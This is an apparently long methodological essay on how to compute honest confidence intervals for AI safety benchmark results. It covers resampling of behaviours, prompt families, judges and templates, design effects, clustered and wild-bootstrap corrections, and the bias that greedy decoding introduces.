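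The true gap is larger than it appears from these figures. When cstorm125 resamples runs, each question contributes one of its eight answers, so ±0.8 is the error of a single run. The simulation's settings imply an error of about ±0.28 for the average of all eight runs and about ±1.34 for new questions. The published ±1.6 is probably higher because it comes from only 30 resamples. Using the fixed-question ±0.28 for new questions would understate the error by a factor of nearly five.

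When two models are compared, this mistake can suggest a difference in the wider pool that doesn't exist. Suppose Model C has the same harmful rate as Model A in that pool and the same generation variance, but is vulnerable to partly different behaviours, so that the correlation between the two models' probabilities is 0.5. With five generations per behaviour, a fixed-list test gives a significant difference whenever the observed rates are more than 1.2 points apart, which would happen for 49% of random lists of 400 behaviours. Most of these differences would be real for the list tested, but none would exist in the wider pool. Using 100 generations per behaviour makes the problem worse, raising the share of lists with a significant difference to 87%.

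cstorm125 also demonstrates a different error, which is wrong for any estimand. The standard deviation of the resampled scores is already the standard error, but some analysts divide it again by the square root of the number of resamples, as if each resample were a new run of the model. With 30 resamples, this shrinks the ±0.8 interval to about ±0.12, less than half the correct width even for the fixed questions. Across 2,000 simulated comparisons between two identical models, the method found a significant difference 40% of the time. Without the extra division, resampling runs almost never did. An analyst who followed Hesterberg's advice and drew 10,000 resamples, but kept the division, would report an interval of about ±0.008 points from the same eight runs.

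## The case for resampling groups of related prompts

The standard error for new behaviours assumes that the behaviours in a benchmark were chosen independently, but often they weren't. Many benchmarks contain a dozen or more prompts made from the same scenario, template or attack target. A model that answers one of these prompts harmfully is more likely to answer the others harmfully too, so 20 prompts from one scenario provide less information about requests in general than 20 unrelated prompts.

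The argument for resampling behaviours then also applies to families of related prompts. Anyone rebuilding the benchmark would start from new scenarios, so the interval should reflect how much the rate depends on the choice of scenarios. A family bootstrap does this by drawing whole families with replacement, keeping all the prompts in each family and all their generations.

### The design effect

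Related prompts affect the variance in the same way as repeated generations, so the formula for pooled generations carries over. If each family has m prompts, and the labels of any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Leslie Kish proposed the design effect in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. When families of related prompts differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for m, the family size in the design effect formula. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

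Suppose Model A's 400 behaviours, with one prompt and one generation each, come from 20 families of 20, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 400/4.8 = 83 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.90 points to 4.16, and the 95% interval around a rate of 17.5% widens from 13.8–21.2% to 9.3–25.7%. Five generations per prompt would reduce the standard error only to 4.07 points, because most of the error comes from the choice of families.

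| Families | Prompts per family | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6 | 250 | 2.40 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.8 | 143 | 3.18 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.8 | 83 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 40 | 8.8 | 91 | 3.98 |

Doubling the number of prompts by writing more variants of the same 20 scenarios barely reduces the uncertainty, as the last row shows. At this correlation, 20 families can never provide more information than 20/0.2 = 100 independent prompts.

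Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same family matters when families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark's effective sample size is only 29% of its prompt count. The correlation can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with an average correlation of 0.896 within a rule. Its effective sample size is about 130 questions. For a model that gets 75% of the questions right, accounting for the correlation widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

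Some benchmarks don't record which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings, numerical representations of their text, and counts each group as one independent sample. This count is right only if prompts in the same group always get the same result. In the example above, it would give 20 independent samples, while the design effect gives 83.

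### Miller's clustered standard error

The design effect is convenient for planning, but it requires a value for ρ. Once the labels are in, Miller's clustered standard error measures the widening directly:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score of prompt i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same family. A pair adds to the sum if both prompts score above average or both score below, and subtracts from it if one scores above and the other below.

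A quicker calculation gives almost exactly the same number. It adds up the deviations from the average within each family, squares each family's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If 9 of the 20 prompts in one family draw harmful responses from Model A, when 3.5 would be average, the family's total deviation is 5.5, and its square is 30.25. Across many families, the squares would average 2.9 if prompts were independent and 13.9, or 4.8 times as much, if ρ were 0.2.

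Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large (1.34 against 0.44). On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which contains 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. The MGSM ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 0.2 in the example is not extreme. Miller suggests publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

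### Three choices of unit in safety research

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants protect renters from housing scams. They wrote 20 scenario families, each with its own property and application process. Each family has one legitimate version and four versions with different types of fraud, all written in three styles, for a total of 15 conversations. Because the conversations in a family share a setting, the bootstrap resamples the 20 families and keeps all 15 conversations from each family drawn.

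Resampling families of related prompts made the intervals much wider for some models. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 58 of the 240 scam conversations, or 24.2%, with an interval of 13.3% to 37.1%. That interval is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be if the conversations were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between conversations in the same family.

Resampling families isn't always more cautious than treating conversations as independent. GPT-4.1 mini intervened in exactly half of the scams, and its interval from resampling families (44.6% to 55.4%) is about 15% narrower than the one for independent conversations. The model caught all 60 examples of one type of fraud and far fewer of the others. Every family contains the same mix of types, so every resample does too, and the differences between types don't widen the interval.

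The families may not be fully independent. The 20 scenarios involve only 12 fictional housing companies, and three scenarios feature the same student-housing operator. If a model's behaviour depends on the type of company, even the interval from resampling families could be too narrow.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that tamper with how an AI agent forms long-term memories. Its benchmark has 1,016 compiled cases, each comparing a clean memory with a tampered one in the same scenario. Some cases include several queries, so Pan and colleagues resample cases to avoid treating queries from the same case as independent.

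But the 1,016 cases come from only 235 scenario families, so related cases still count as independent. This probably matters little for results on a single type of attack, where each family seems to contribute at most one case. It matters more for averages over the five types. On multiple-choice tasks, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 35.2% of the time on average, with an interval of 32.3% to 38.2%. If cases from the same family had outcomes correlated at 0.2, that interval should be roughly 30% wider.

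Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied agents that remember which actions a user has approved. They ran each attack once with no earlier approvals and once with approvals left over from up to 64 harmless tasks. They resampled injection targets, each of which combines a test environment, a user's task and an attacker's objective. Each draw included both outcomes for a target, which kept the comparison paired. After 64 tasks, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 35.1 points higher than with no leftover approvals, with an interval of 30.6 to 39.5.

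That is close to the interval that 508 independent attack cases would give, probably because the unit is so narrow that few cases share one. The same objective can appear with many user tasks, and each combination counts as a new target. If a model tends to carry out certain attack objectives whatever the user task, resampling objectives would give a wider interval. An analyst who isn't sure which level is right can compute both intervals and see whether the conclusion changes.

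### Alternative wordings of one behaviour

A family can also consist of several wordings of a single behaviour, and how to resample them depends on why they were included. MGSM's ten languages are of interest in themselves, so whenever the bootstrap draws a problem, it should keep all ten versions together as a fixed set. The same applies if a regulator requires a test in three specified wordings. The interval then applies to new behaviours tested in those same wordings.

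A researcher who collects five paraphrases of each request usually wants to know how the model responds to any phrasing of it, not just those five. If each behaviour has its own randomly chosen paraphrases, the family bootstrap needs no extra step to account for this choice, because the averages for each behaviour already vary with which paraphrases were picked, as they do with generation noise.

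If every behaviour uses the same few templates, however, the family bootstrap misses the error that comes from the choice of templates, because every resample contains the same ones. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, Llama intervened in 32.5% of scams written with obvious warning signs but only 17.5% of those in neutral language. Its overall rate of 24.2% depends on the mix of styles, and the interval around that rate doesn't cover how the model would do with a style other than the three tested. To cover untried templates, an analyst has to resample or model the templates as well.

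### Comparing models across families

The design effect for one model's rate can be badly wrong for a comparison between models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9 and makes the 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. But all four models answered every prompt, so comparisons between them are paired, and the grouping makes them more precise. Applying the same design effect would widen the intervals for these comparisons when they should be narrower.

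Miller avoids the problem by applying the clustered formula to the differences between two models' scores. Models A and B differ only on the 60 wavering behaviours, where their chances of a harmful response are 10 points apart. Even if those 60 made up exactly three of the 20 families, the paired standard error with one generation per prompt would rise only from 1.37 points to 1.57. Multiplying 1.37 by √4.8 would give 3.00 points, nearly twice the correct value. Taking differences helps less when the two models are vulnerable to different families, because their differences are then strongly correlated within each family.

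### Whether 20 families are enough

A family bootstrap with 20 families has only 20 independent observations, however many prompts each family contains. Standard errors from both clustered formulas and the cluster bootstrap tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes this problem and says that language model evaluations often have only 2 to 10 sources.

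If families are equal in size and their averages are roughly normally distributed, the shortfall is easy to calculate. With G families, the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (G − 1)/G. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also ignores the fact that the standard error is itself an estimate. For 400 prompts with a correlation of 0.2 within families, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is approximately as follows:

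| Families | Coverage when resampling prompts | Coverage when resampling families |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 85% |
| 10 | 49% | 90% |
| 20 | 63% | 93% |
| 50 | 79% | 94% |

With 20 families, the family bootstrap's coverage is 2 points below its target and the prompt bootstrap's is 32 points below. When there are few families, it is therefore better to correct the family interval than to go back to resampling prompts. Coverage in practice is likely to be somewhat lower than in the table, because harmful responses are often concentrated in a few families and families often differ in size.

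For a simple average over families of equal size, we can correct the interval by treating the 20 family averages as the data, using the textbook standard error and replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the value from the t-distribution for 20 observations. Model A's interval becomes 8.8% to 26.2%. The CR2 adjustment, which Bell and McCaffrey introduced in 2002, extends the correction to families of unequal size and to more complicated estimates.

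Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (a different Miller) proposed another remedy in 2008, the wild cluster bootstrap. It can test whether two models have the same harmful-response rate.

1. Compute the difference between the models on every prompt, and a t-statistic (the average difference divided by its clustered standard error).
2. For each family, flip a coin. On heads, leave the family's differences alone; on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
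3. Recompute the t-statistic and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these t-statistics that are at least as far from zero as the original.

Choosing the sign of each family's difference by coin flip is a reasonable way to simulate chance if the differences would be symmetric around zero for equally safe models. Symmetry is more plausible for a difference between models than for a single low harmful rate. The method also needs enough families. Five families allow only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. Twenty families allow more than a million patterns.

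Statisticians disagree about how many clusters the method needs. According to *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters*, simulations by Cameron and colleagues suggest that it works well with as few as five. *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* found that bootstrap remedies of this kind perform poorly with fewer than eleven. Twenty families of similar size are enough by either standard.

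These corrections can't account for scenarios missing from the prompt set. Xu and colleagues used only prompt families about online rentals, and they warn against reading their intervals as guarantees about deployment. When they left out one family at a time, the results for Llama and GPT-4o changed more than those for other models, which suggests that these two models' results depend more on the particular housing scenario.

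Authors who are still designing a benchmark can avoid much of the problem by writing more families. Splitting 400 prompts into 40 families of 10 would cut Model A's standard error from 4.16 points to 3.18 if ρ is 0.2. The actual reduction depends on ρ, which is hard to estimate from a small pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely enough to plan the main trial.

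## The case for resampling or modelling several levels at once

Each method so far resamples one kind of unit: behaviours, generations or families of prompts. But the harmful-response rate can also depend on the wording of the requests, the judge that labels the responses and, for some claims, the training run that produced the model. The reason to work at several levels at once is that an interval should reflect every source of variation the claim covers.

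The sources of variation that matter depend on the claim. A company that releases a model gives its users one fixed set of weights, so an interval for that model doesn't need to include variation between training runs. If a researcher reports that a new training method halves the harmful rate, the interval must include that variation, because anyone else who applies the method will get different weights.

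Sources of uncertainty that all the behaviours share are the most dangerous to leave out, because adding behaviours doesn't average them away. Suppose that equally reasonable judges would give Model A harmful rates with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five generations per behaviour, the standard error for new behaviours is 1.69 points, and including the variation between judges raises it to 2.62. An interval that ignores this variation would contain the mean rate across judges 79% of the time. With 4,000 behaviours, the interval would be much narrower and would contain that rate only 39% of the time.

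*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Intervals based on one judge model and one judging prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, make a strong case for resampling every level. Their benchmark tests AI agents operating 15 phone apps, each with a set of scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario runs in many configurations, which differ in the stored data, the visual theme and the starting screen, and the agent attempts each sampled configuration 20 times. In a simulation based on these data, 95% intervals that resampled only the attempts contained the true score 17%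 of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%.

These results are good evidence against leaving scenarios out of the resampling, but weaker evidence for resampling the lower levels, because none of the three versions resampled only scenarios and kept everything inside each one together. That version would correspond to the behaviour bootstrap, and the variance formula suggests that it would also have come close to 95%.

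### Why two stages count generation noise twice

For behaviours and generations, the multi-level method is the two-stage bootstrap.

1. Draw n behaviours at random with replacement.
2. For each drawn behaviour, draw k labels with replacement from its k stored labels.
3. Compute the harmful rate from the drawn labels, then repeat and form the interval as in the behaviour bootstrap.

Two-stage resampling appears to follow Hesterberg's advice to resample in the way the data arose, since the benchmark's designers chose the behaviours before the model generated responses. It would work if the analyst knew each behaviour's true probability pᵢ. The first stage would then reproduce the between-behaviour variance B, and the second would add the generation noise once.

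But the analyst has only the observed averages p̂ᵢ, which already contain generation noise. The first stage therefore reproduces B + W/k, the full variance of one behaviour's average. The second stage redraws the labels, which adds (k − 1)/k of W/k on average, as in the within-behaviour bootstrap. The total is

two-stage variance = (B + W/k + (k − 1)/k × W/k) / n

The last term inside the brackets is the excess. For Model A with five generations, B is 0.1069, W/k is 0.0075 and the excess is 0.0060, so the excess raises the standard error only from 1.69 to 1.73 points. The excess matters more when generation noise makes up most of the variance. If every behaviour had the same chance of harm, B would be zero and the standard error would be 34% too large with five generations. The overstatement can never exceed 41%, because the second stage can at most double the variance.

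Paired comparisons are often close to this worst case, because most of the variance left after pairing can be generation noise. The table shows both standard errors, in percentage points, for Model A's rate and for the difference between Models A and B.

| Generations per behaviour | Model A's rate, behaviour bootstrap | Model A's rate, two-stage | A minus B, behaviour bootstrap | A minus B, two-stage |
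|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

With five generations, the second stage widens the typical interval for the difference between the models from [0.3, 2.7] points to [−0.1, 3.1], which includes zero. An analyst who saw that the second stage barely affected each model's own rate could easily miss that it had changed the result of the comparison.

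### Indeed's simulation of five strategies

Indeed tested the two-stage bootstrap against four alternatives. Its simulated model assigns one of four labels to each input and is right 70% of the time. The estimand is this accuracy for a single run on new inputs. For each setting, Indeed ran 2,000 trials with 5,000 bootstrap resamples in each. The results for 200 inputs were as follows:

| Strategy | Runs per input | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width (points) |
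|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs, with only one run of each | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Resample inputs and keep all their runs (the behaviour bootstrap) | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Resample inputs, then runs (two-stage) | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Resample inputs, then pick one run of each (single draw) | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Reduce each input's runs to their most common label, then resample inputs | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 |

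The coverage figures have a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the first two strategies both have coverage close to 95%. The behaviour bootstrap gives an interval less than half as wide because it uses five times as many runs. The formula above predicts a two-stage interval that is 31% too wide and has 99.0% coverage, almost exactly what Indeed found.

The single-draw interval is too wide for a different reason. The estimate averages all five runs, but each resample contains only one run per input, so it is as noisy as a benchmark with one run. The 12.7-point width would be correct for such a benchmark, so an analyst who has five runs could use single draw to predict how precise a test with one run per input would be.

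The most-common-label strategy fails because it estimates how often the majority of five answers is right, rather than how often a single answer is right. When a model is usually right, the majority is right more often than a single answer. In this simulation, the intervals centre on the majority's accuracy of about 88% and never include the single-answer accuracy of 70%. With three runs, coverage was already down to 6.7%.

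Taking the majority of several responses can hide harm in a safety benchmark. A behaviour that draws a harmful response 20% of the time would get a harmful majority in only 6% of sets of five responses. Model B's 60 wavering behaviours are each harmful 40% of the time, so taking majorities would lower its expected rate from 16.0% to 14.8%. Model A's rate would stay at 17.5%, because its wavering behaviours are harmful exactly half the time. The gap between the two models would grow from 1.5 points to 2.7 without either model changing. Indeed notes that a majority is the right target if the deployed system takes a majority of several answers.

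The simulated inputs differ very little in difficulty. The chance of a correct answer ranges from 62% to 77%, depending on the true label, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.025. This makes generation noise unusually important and exaggerates the differences between strategies. For Model A's rate, where the intraclass correlation is 0.74, the two-stage interval would cover the true rate about 95.6% of the time.

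But low intraclass correlations occur in real comparisons too. *Indeed* also tested five models on maths and biology questions, comparing their accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning. The intraclass correlation of the difference ranged from about 0 to 0.89. For the difference between Models A and B it is 0.017, even lower than in the simulation.

### Other tests of the second stage

*Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of resampling 1,000 items with five responses each. Two keep every item and either pick one response at random or resample all five. The other four resample the items and then keep all five responses, keep only the first, pick one at random or resample all five. For each strategy, Wein and colleagues measured how far the estimated p-value for the difference between two systems was from the true p-value in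 their simulation.

Resampling items and keeping all responses performed best overall. When the two systems were identical, its smallest error was 0.006, compared with 0.021 for the two-stage version. In a second simulation, based on human ratings of toxic comments, the smallest errors were 0.0001 and 0.004. This agrees with Indeed's result, but it is weaker evidence about intervals because each figure is a strategy's lowest error across up to nine experiments with different performance measures, and because an accurate p-value doesn't guarantee correct coverage.

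Theory also supports keeping clusters whole. *Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) showed that the cluster bootstrap, the general form of the behaviour bootstrap, gives consistent variance estimates under both of the statistical models studied. A consistent estimate approaches the true variance as the number of clusters grows. The paper also reported "excess variation" in the two-stage bootstrap, but found that the cluster bootstrap underestimated the variance when there were few clusters.

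That last problem can make the two-stage bootstrap look better than it is. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated a classifier's results on texts by different people, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap had 91.7% coverage and the two-stage bootstrap 94.7%. Both methods added an artificial person with one success and one failure to stabilise the intervals. With about three texts per person, the two-stage bootstrap was too conservative.

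The good result with 30 texts probably comes from two errors cancelling. Having only 20 people makes the cluster interval too narrow, and double counting widens it by roughly the right amount. Something similar would happen if Model A's 400 behaviours came from 20 families with a correlation of 0.2. Resampling families and then prompts would give a margin of about ±8.6 points, close to the ±8.7 points from the t-distribution. The t-distribution is better because it corrects directly for the number of families, whereas the size of the double counting depends on how many prompts each family has and how similar their results are.

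### When a second stage is right

If the claim is only about the listed behaviours, resampling generations is correct, and the first stage should be dropped. D'Oro and colleagues do the same one level higher. They consider their 15 apps a curated set, so they keep every app in every resample and start by resampling the scenarios within each app. In a hierarchy like this, a good rule is to resample the highest level that the claim treats as random and keep everything beneath it together. By that rule, D'Oro and colleagues could have resampled only the scenarios. Their extra stages probably did little harm, because about 68% of configurations produced no successes and the other 32% produced only successes, so there was little variation between attempts to double-count.

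A second stage also has a role when the behaviours are a random sample from a known, finite list. If the benchmark covers a share f of the list, the finite-population formula amounts to giving the behaviour bootstrap's variance a weight of 1 − f and the generation noise a weight of f:

(1 − f) × (B + W/k)/n + f × (W/k)/n = ((1 − f) × B + W/k)/n

An ordinary two-stage bootstrap counts the variation from both stages in full. If Model A's 400 behaviours came from a list of 500, the bootstrap would give a standard error of 1.73 points with five generations, about twice the correct 0.85.

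### Judges and templates that every behaviour shares

A two-stage bootstrap assumes a hierarchy in which each generation belongs to a single behaviour. Judges and templates don't fit this hierarchy when the same ones are used for every behaviour. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The data form a grid, with a row for each behaviour and a column for each judge or template.

Treating a grid of tasks and runs as a hierarchy, with tasks nested within runs, can make an interval too narrow. *GraSP* (2026), a study of AI agents, ran the same tasks three times. Its bootstrap draws three runs with replacement, then draws tasks separately within each run, as if the tasks in different runs were unrelated. But a hard task tends to be hard in all three runs, so the separate draws shrink the between-task part of the estimated variance to a third of its true size.

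For Model A's harmful rate with three generations per behaviour, this procedure would give a standard error of 1.19 points instead of 1.73. The intervals in *GraSP* are probably less affected, because they come from paired comparisons of two methods. Resampling tasks and keeping each task's three runs together would avoid the problem.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also uses a two-stage bootstrap on partly crossed data. It resamples the 53 runners of the tests and then each runner's cases, although the runners share cases. The paper describes this as a correction for the main source of dependence, not as a full crossed resample.

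*The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) develops a resampling method for grids of data, such as film ratings with customers as rows and films as columns. Netflix had released more than 100 million ratings. Treating them as independent would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000, because so many ratings are of the same popular films. The method can also be applied to a grid of behaviours and templates.

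1. Draw n behaviours with replacement.
2. Independently, draw m templates with replacement, where m is the number of templates in the data.
3. Keep the labels where the drawn rows and columns meet. If a behaviour came up twice and a template three times, their label counts six times.
4. Average the labels, record the result and repeat.

The method needs no statistical model and works with missing cells, which is useful when some judges label only part of the data. But it counts the noise specific to each cell about three times. Owen calls the result "mildly conservative" and cites a proof by McCullagh (2000) that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data, even for a plain average over a complete grid.

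Suppose an analyst tests Model A on its 400 behaviours in five shared templates, with one generation for each combination. Templates shift the harmful rate with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the variances B and W stay as before. The correct standard error for new behaviours and new templates is 2.16 points. The behaviour bootstrap gives 1.69 because it misses the template variance. Owen's method gives 2.14 because two errors nearly cancel. It counts the cell noise 2.6 times, but a resample of five templates captures only four fifths of the template variance. The 95% interval should still extend further than 1.96 standard errors, since five templates are too few to estimate the template variance precisely.

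*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more factors, such as behaviours, templates and judges. Each label's weight is the product of the number of times its behaviour, template and judge were drawn. With three factors that each have many levels, the variance estimate includes the cell noise about seven times instead of once. This is often tolerable because averaging over all the cells already makes that noise small.

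### Estimating each source separately

Variance-component models avoid double counting by estimating the variance from each source and adding up those that the claim covers. Messing's version applies to N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R repeated calls. Its main terms are

variance = items/N + wordings/V + judges/M + (items × judges)/(N × M) + … + repeats/(N × V × M × R)

Each name stands for the variance from that source. The items × judges term covers judges' disagreement about particular items, beyond overall differences in strictness. An analyst runs a small pilot that pairs every item with every wording and judge, then fits the model to estimate the variances. The analyst then changes N, V, M or R in the formula to see which design would be most precise for a given budget.

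Messing tried this on 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models labelled 141 items made up of four models' responses. The judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%. In this study and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored the judging process were 53% to 70% too small.

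The formula also showed that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every call eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

Judges probably vary this much on borderline responses, but the exact shares are uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from three judges is very imprecise. If judges' average ratings follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it. The items were also fixed pairs of prompts and responses, so the repeated calls measured noise in the judges, not how much the harmful rate would change if the tested models answered again. Measuring that would require several generations per prompt from each tested model.

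The pilot's result also depends on which prompt wordings it includes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, differences among four prompt wordings accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompt wording to 70%.

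Messing's intervals also allow for judges outside the panel. If the claim concerns only the three judges tested, the intervals are too wide, with 99% to 100% coverage. For that claim, Messing recommends resampling the items and keeping the judges and prompts fixed.

The UK AI Security Institute uses Bayesian models with a similar structure. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) models the log-odds of a result (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability) as a sum of effects. For a safety benchmark, these could be an overall baseline, an effect for each hazard category and an effect for each behaviour. The effects at each level come from a shared distribution whose spread is estimated from the data.

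This leads to partial pooling, in which estimates for groups with little data draw partly on data from the other groups. If a hazard category has only five behaviours and none drew a harmful response, the model estimates a rate between zero and the average for the other categories. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The main problem with the fixed prior of Longjohn and colleagues was that it pulled the estimate for every behaviour towards 50%. Partial pooling avoids this because the data determine the centre of the distribution.

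Fitting the model requires each individual label, with its behaviour and category. Separating behaviour effects from generation noise also requires repeated generations. The analyst must choose prior distributions, compare candidate models and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software handles the fitting, but the Institute intends it for people who have already explored their data and understand the model they want to use.

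*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared these models with the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort changed a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's. That stability is useful when each test is expensive, but it doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior can keep an estimate steady around the wrong value.

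NIST found that mixed models, the non-Bayesian counterparts of these models, gave similar average scores to simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently when the model was well specified. Both kinds of model usually assume that the log-odds of different behaviours follow a bell curve, which isn't true of Model A. Of its behaviours, 300 have a probability of exactly 0 and 40 have a probability of exactly 1, so their log-odds are infinite, and the other 60 all have the same intermediate probability. An analyst could check for this problem by simulating labels from the fitted model and seeing whether as many behaviours get five matching labels as in the real data. The behaviour bootstrap doesn't need this check because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

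## Whether one generation per behaviour is enough for an honest interval

Mixed models and within-behaviour resampling need repeated generations, but many safety benchmarks store only one response per behaviour. For an average harmful rate, one response per behaviour is enough for a correct interval if each response was an independent random draw, although more would make the interval narrower. Researchers who resample behaviours in such data often warn that their interval leaves out the variability of the model's responses, as *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* does, but this warning is usually wrong for an average rate.

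### Why single labels already include generation noise

Suppose Model A answers each of its 400 behaviours once. The 40 behaviours that are always harmful give 40 harmful labels and the 60 wavering ones give about 30, so a typical run has 70 harmful labels and 330 harmless ones. The behaviour bootstrap resamples these 400 labels. Their variance is 0.175 × 0.825 = 0.1444, which is the sum of the between-behaviour and generation variances. The labels already include generation noise because chance decided which of the 60 wavering behaviours came out harmful. We can't tell from the labels which behaviours are wavering, but we don't need to know that to calculate an interval for the average.

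Model D always responds harmfully to 17.5% of behaviours and never to the rest. A typical run also gives 70 harmful labels and 330 harmless ones, so the bootstrap produces the same interval as for Model A. That interval is right for both models because their single-generation rates have the same standard error for new behaviours.

Similarly, a pollster who asks 1,000 people a question once doesn't widen the margin of error to allow for the chance that some of them would have answered differently the next day. Wang found the same pattern in comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, although most of it came from the models' answers at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2.

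Single labels already include generation noise. If they didn't, adding generations would widen the interval, but five generations per behaviour cut Model A's standard error from 1.90 points to 1.69. In Indeed's simulation, intervals from one run per input had coverage of 95.2% to 96.0%. An analyst who took the warning literally and added a separate estimate of the generation variance would count that variance twice, which for Model A would raise the standard error to 2.13 points and the coverage to about 97%.

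### Responses generated at temperature zero

The argument requires responses drawn at the settings that the claim is about. The judge-prompt study generated its responses at temperature zero, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes as common in academic benchmarks. An interval from these greedy responses is correct for a model used with greedy decoding, but not for a chatbot that samples its responses.

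Suppose an evaluator tests Model B at temperature zero, and each behaviour gets its more likely outcome. The 60 behaviours that are harmful 40% of the time in normal use all score 0. The measured rate is 10% instead of 16%, with an interval of 7.1% to 12.9%. Adding behaviours or changing the resampling unit can't correct this error, just as it can't correct the bias of a hand-picked list.

Greedy decoding can distort comparisons between models even more. If Model A's wavering behaviours were harmful 51% of the time, its greedy rate would be 25%, and a true gap of less than 2 points between the models would look like a gap of 15.

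Real responses don't follow this rounding rule exactly, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely outcome. For example, a model might have three ways to start a refusal, with probabilities of 25%, 20% and 15%, and one way to start a compliant answer, with a probability of 40%. It would refuse in 60% of sampled responses but always comply under greedy decoding. The bias can therefore go in either direction.

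Published results also vary in how temperature affects the rate of harmful responses. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-32B rose from 87.4% with greedy decoding to 90.1% at temperature 1. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered 16% of plain harmful requests harmfully at temperature 0 and 12% at temperature 1. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 malicious requests and found that the average success rate of a single attempt was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures.

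The bias may therefore be small for many models, but a greedy run can't show whether it is. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, and give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing one model's greedy rate with another's sampled rate is a similar mistake, and larger samples don't fix it. The simplest remedy is to generate responses at the temperature users will get.

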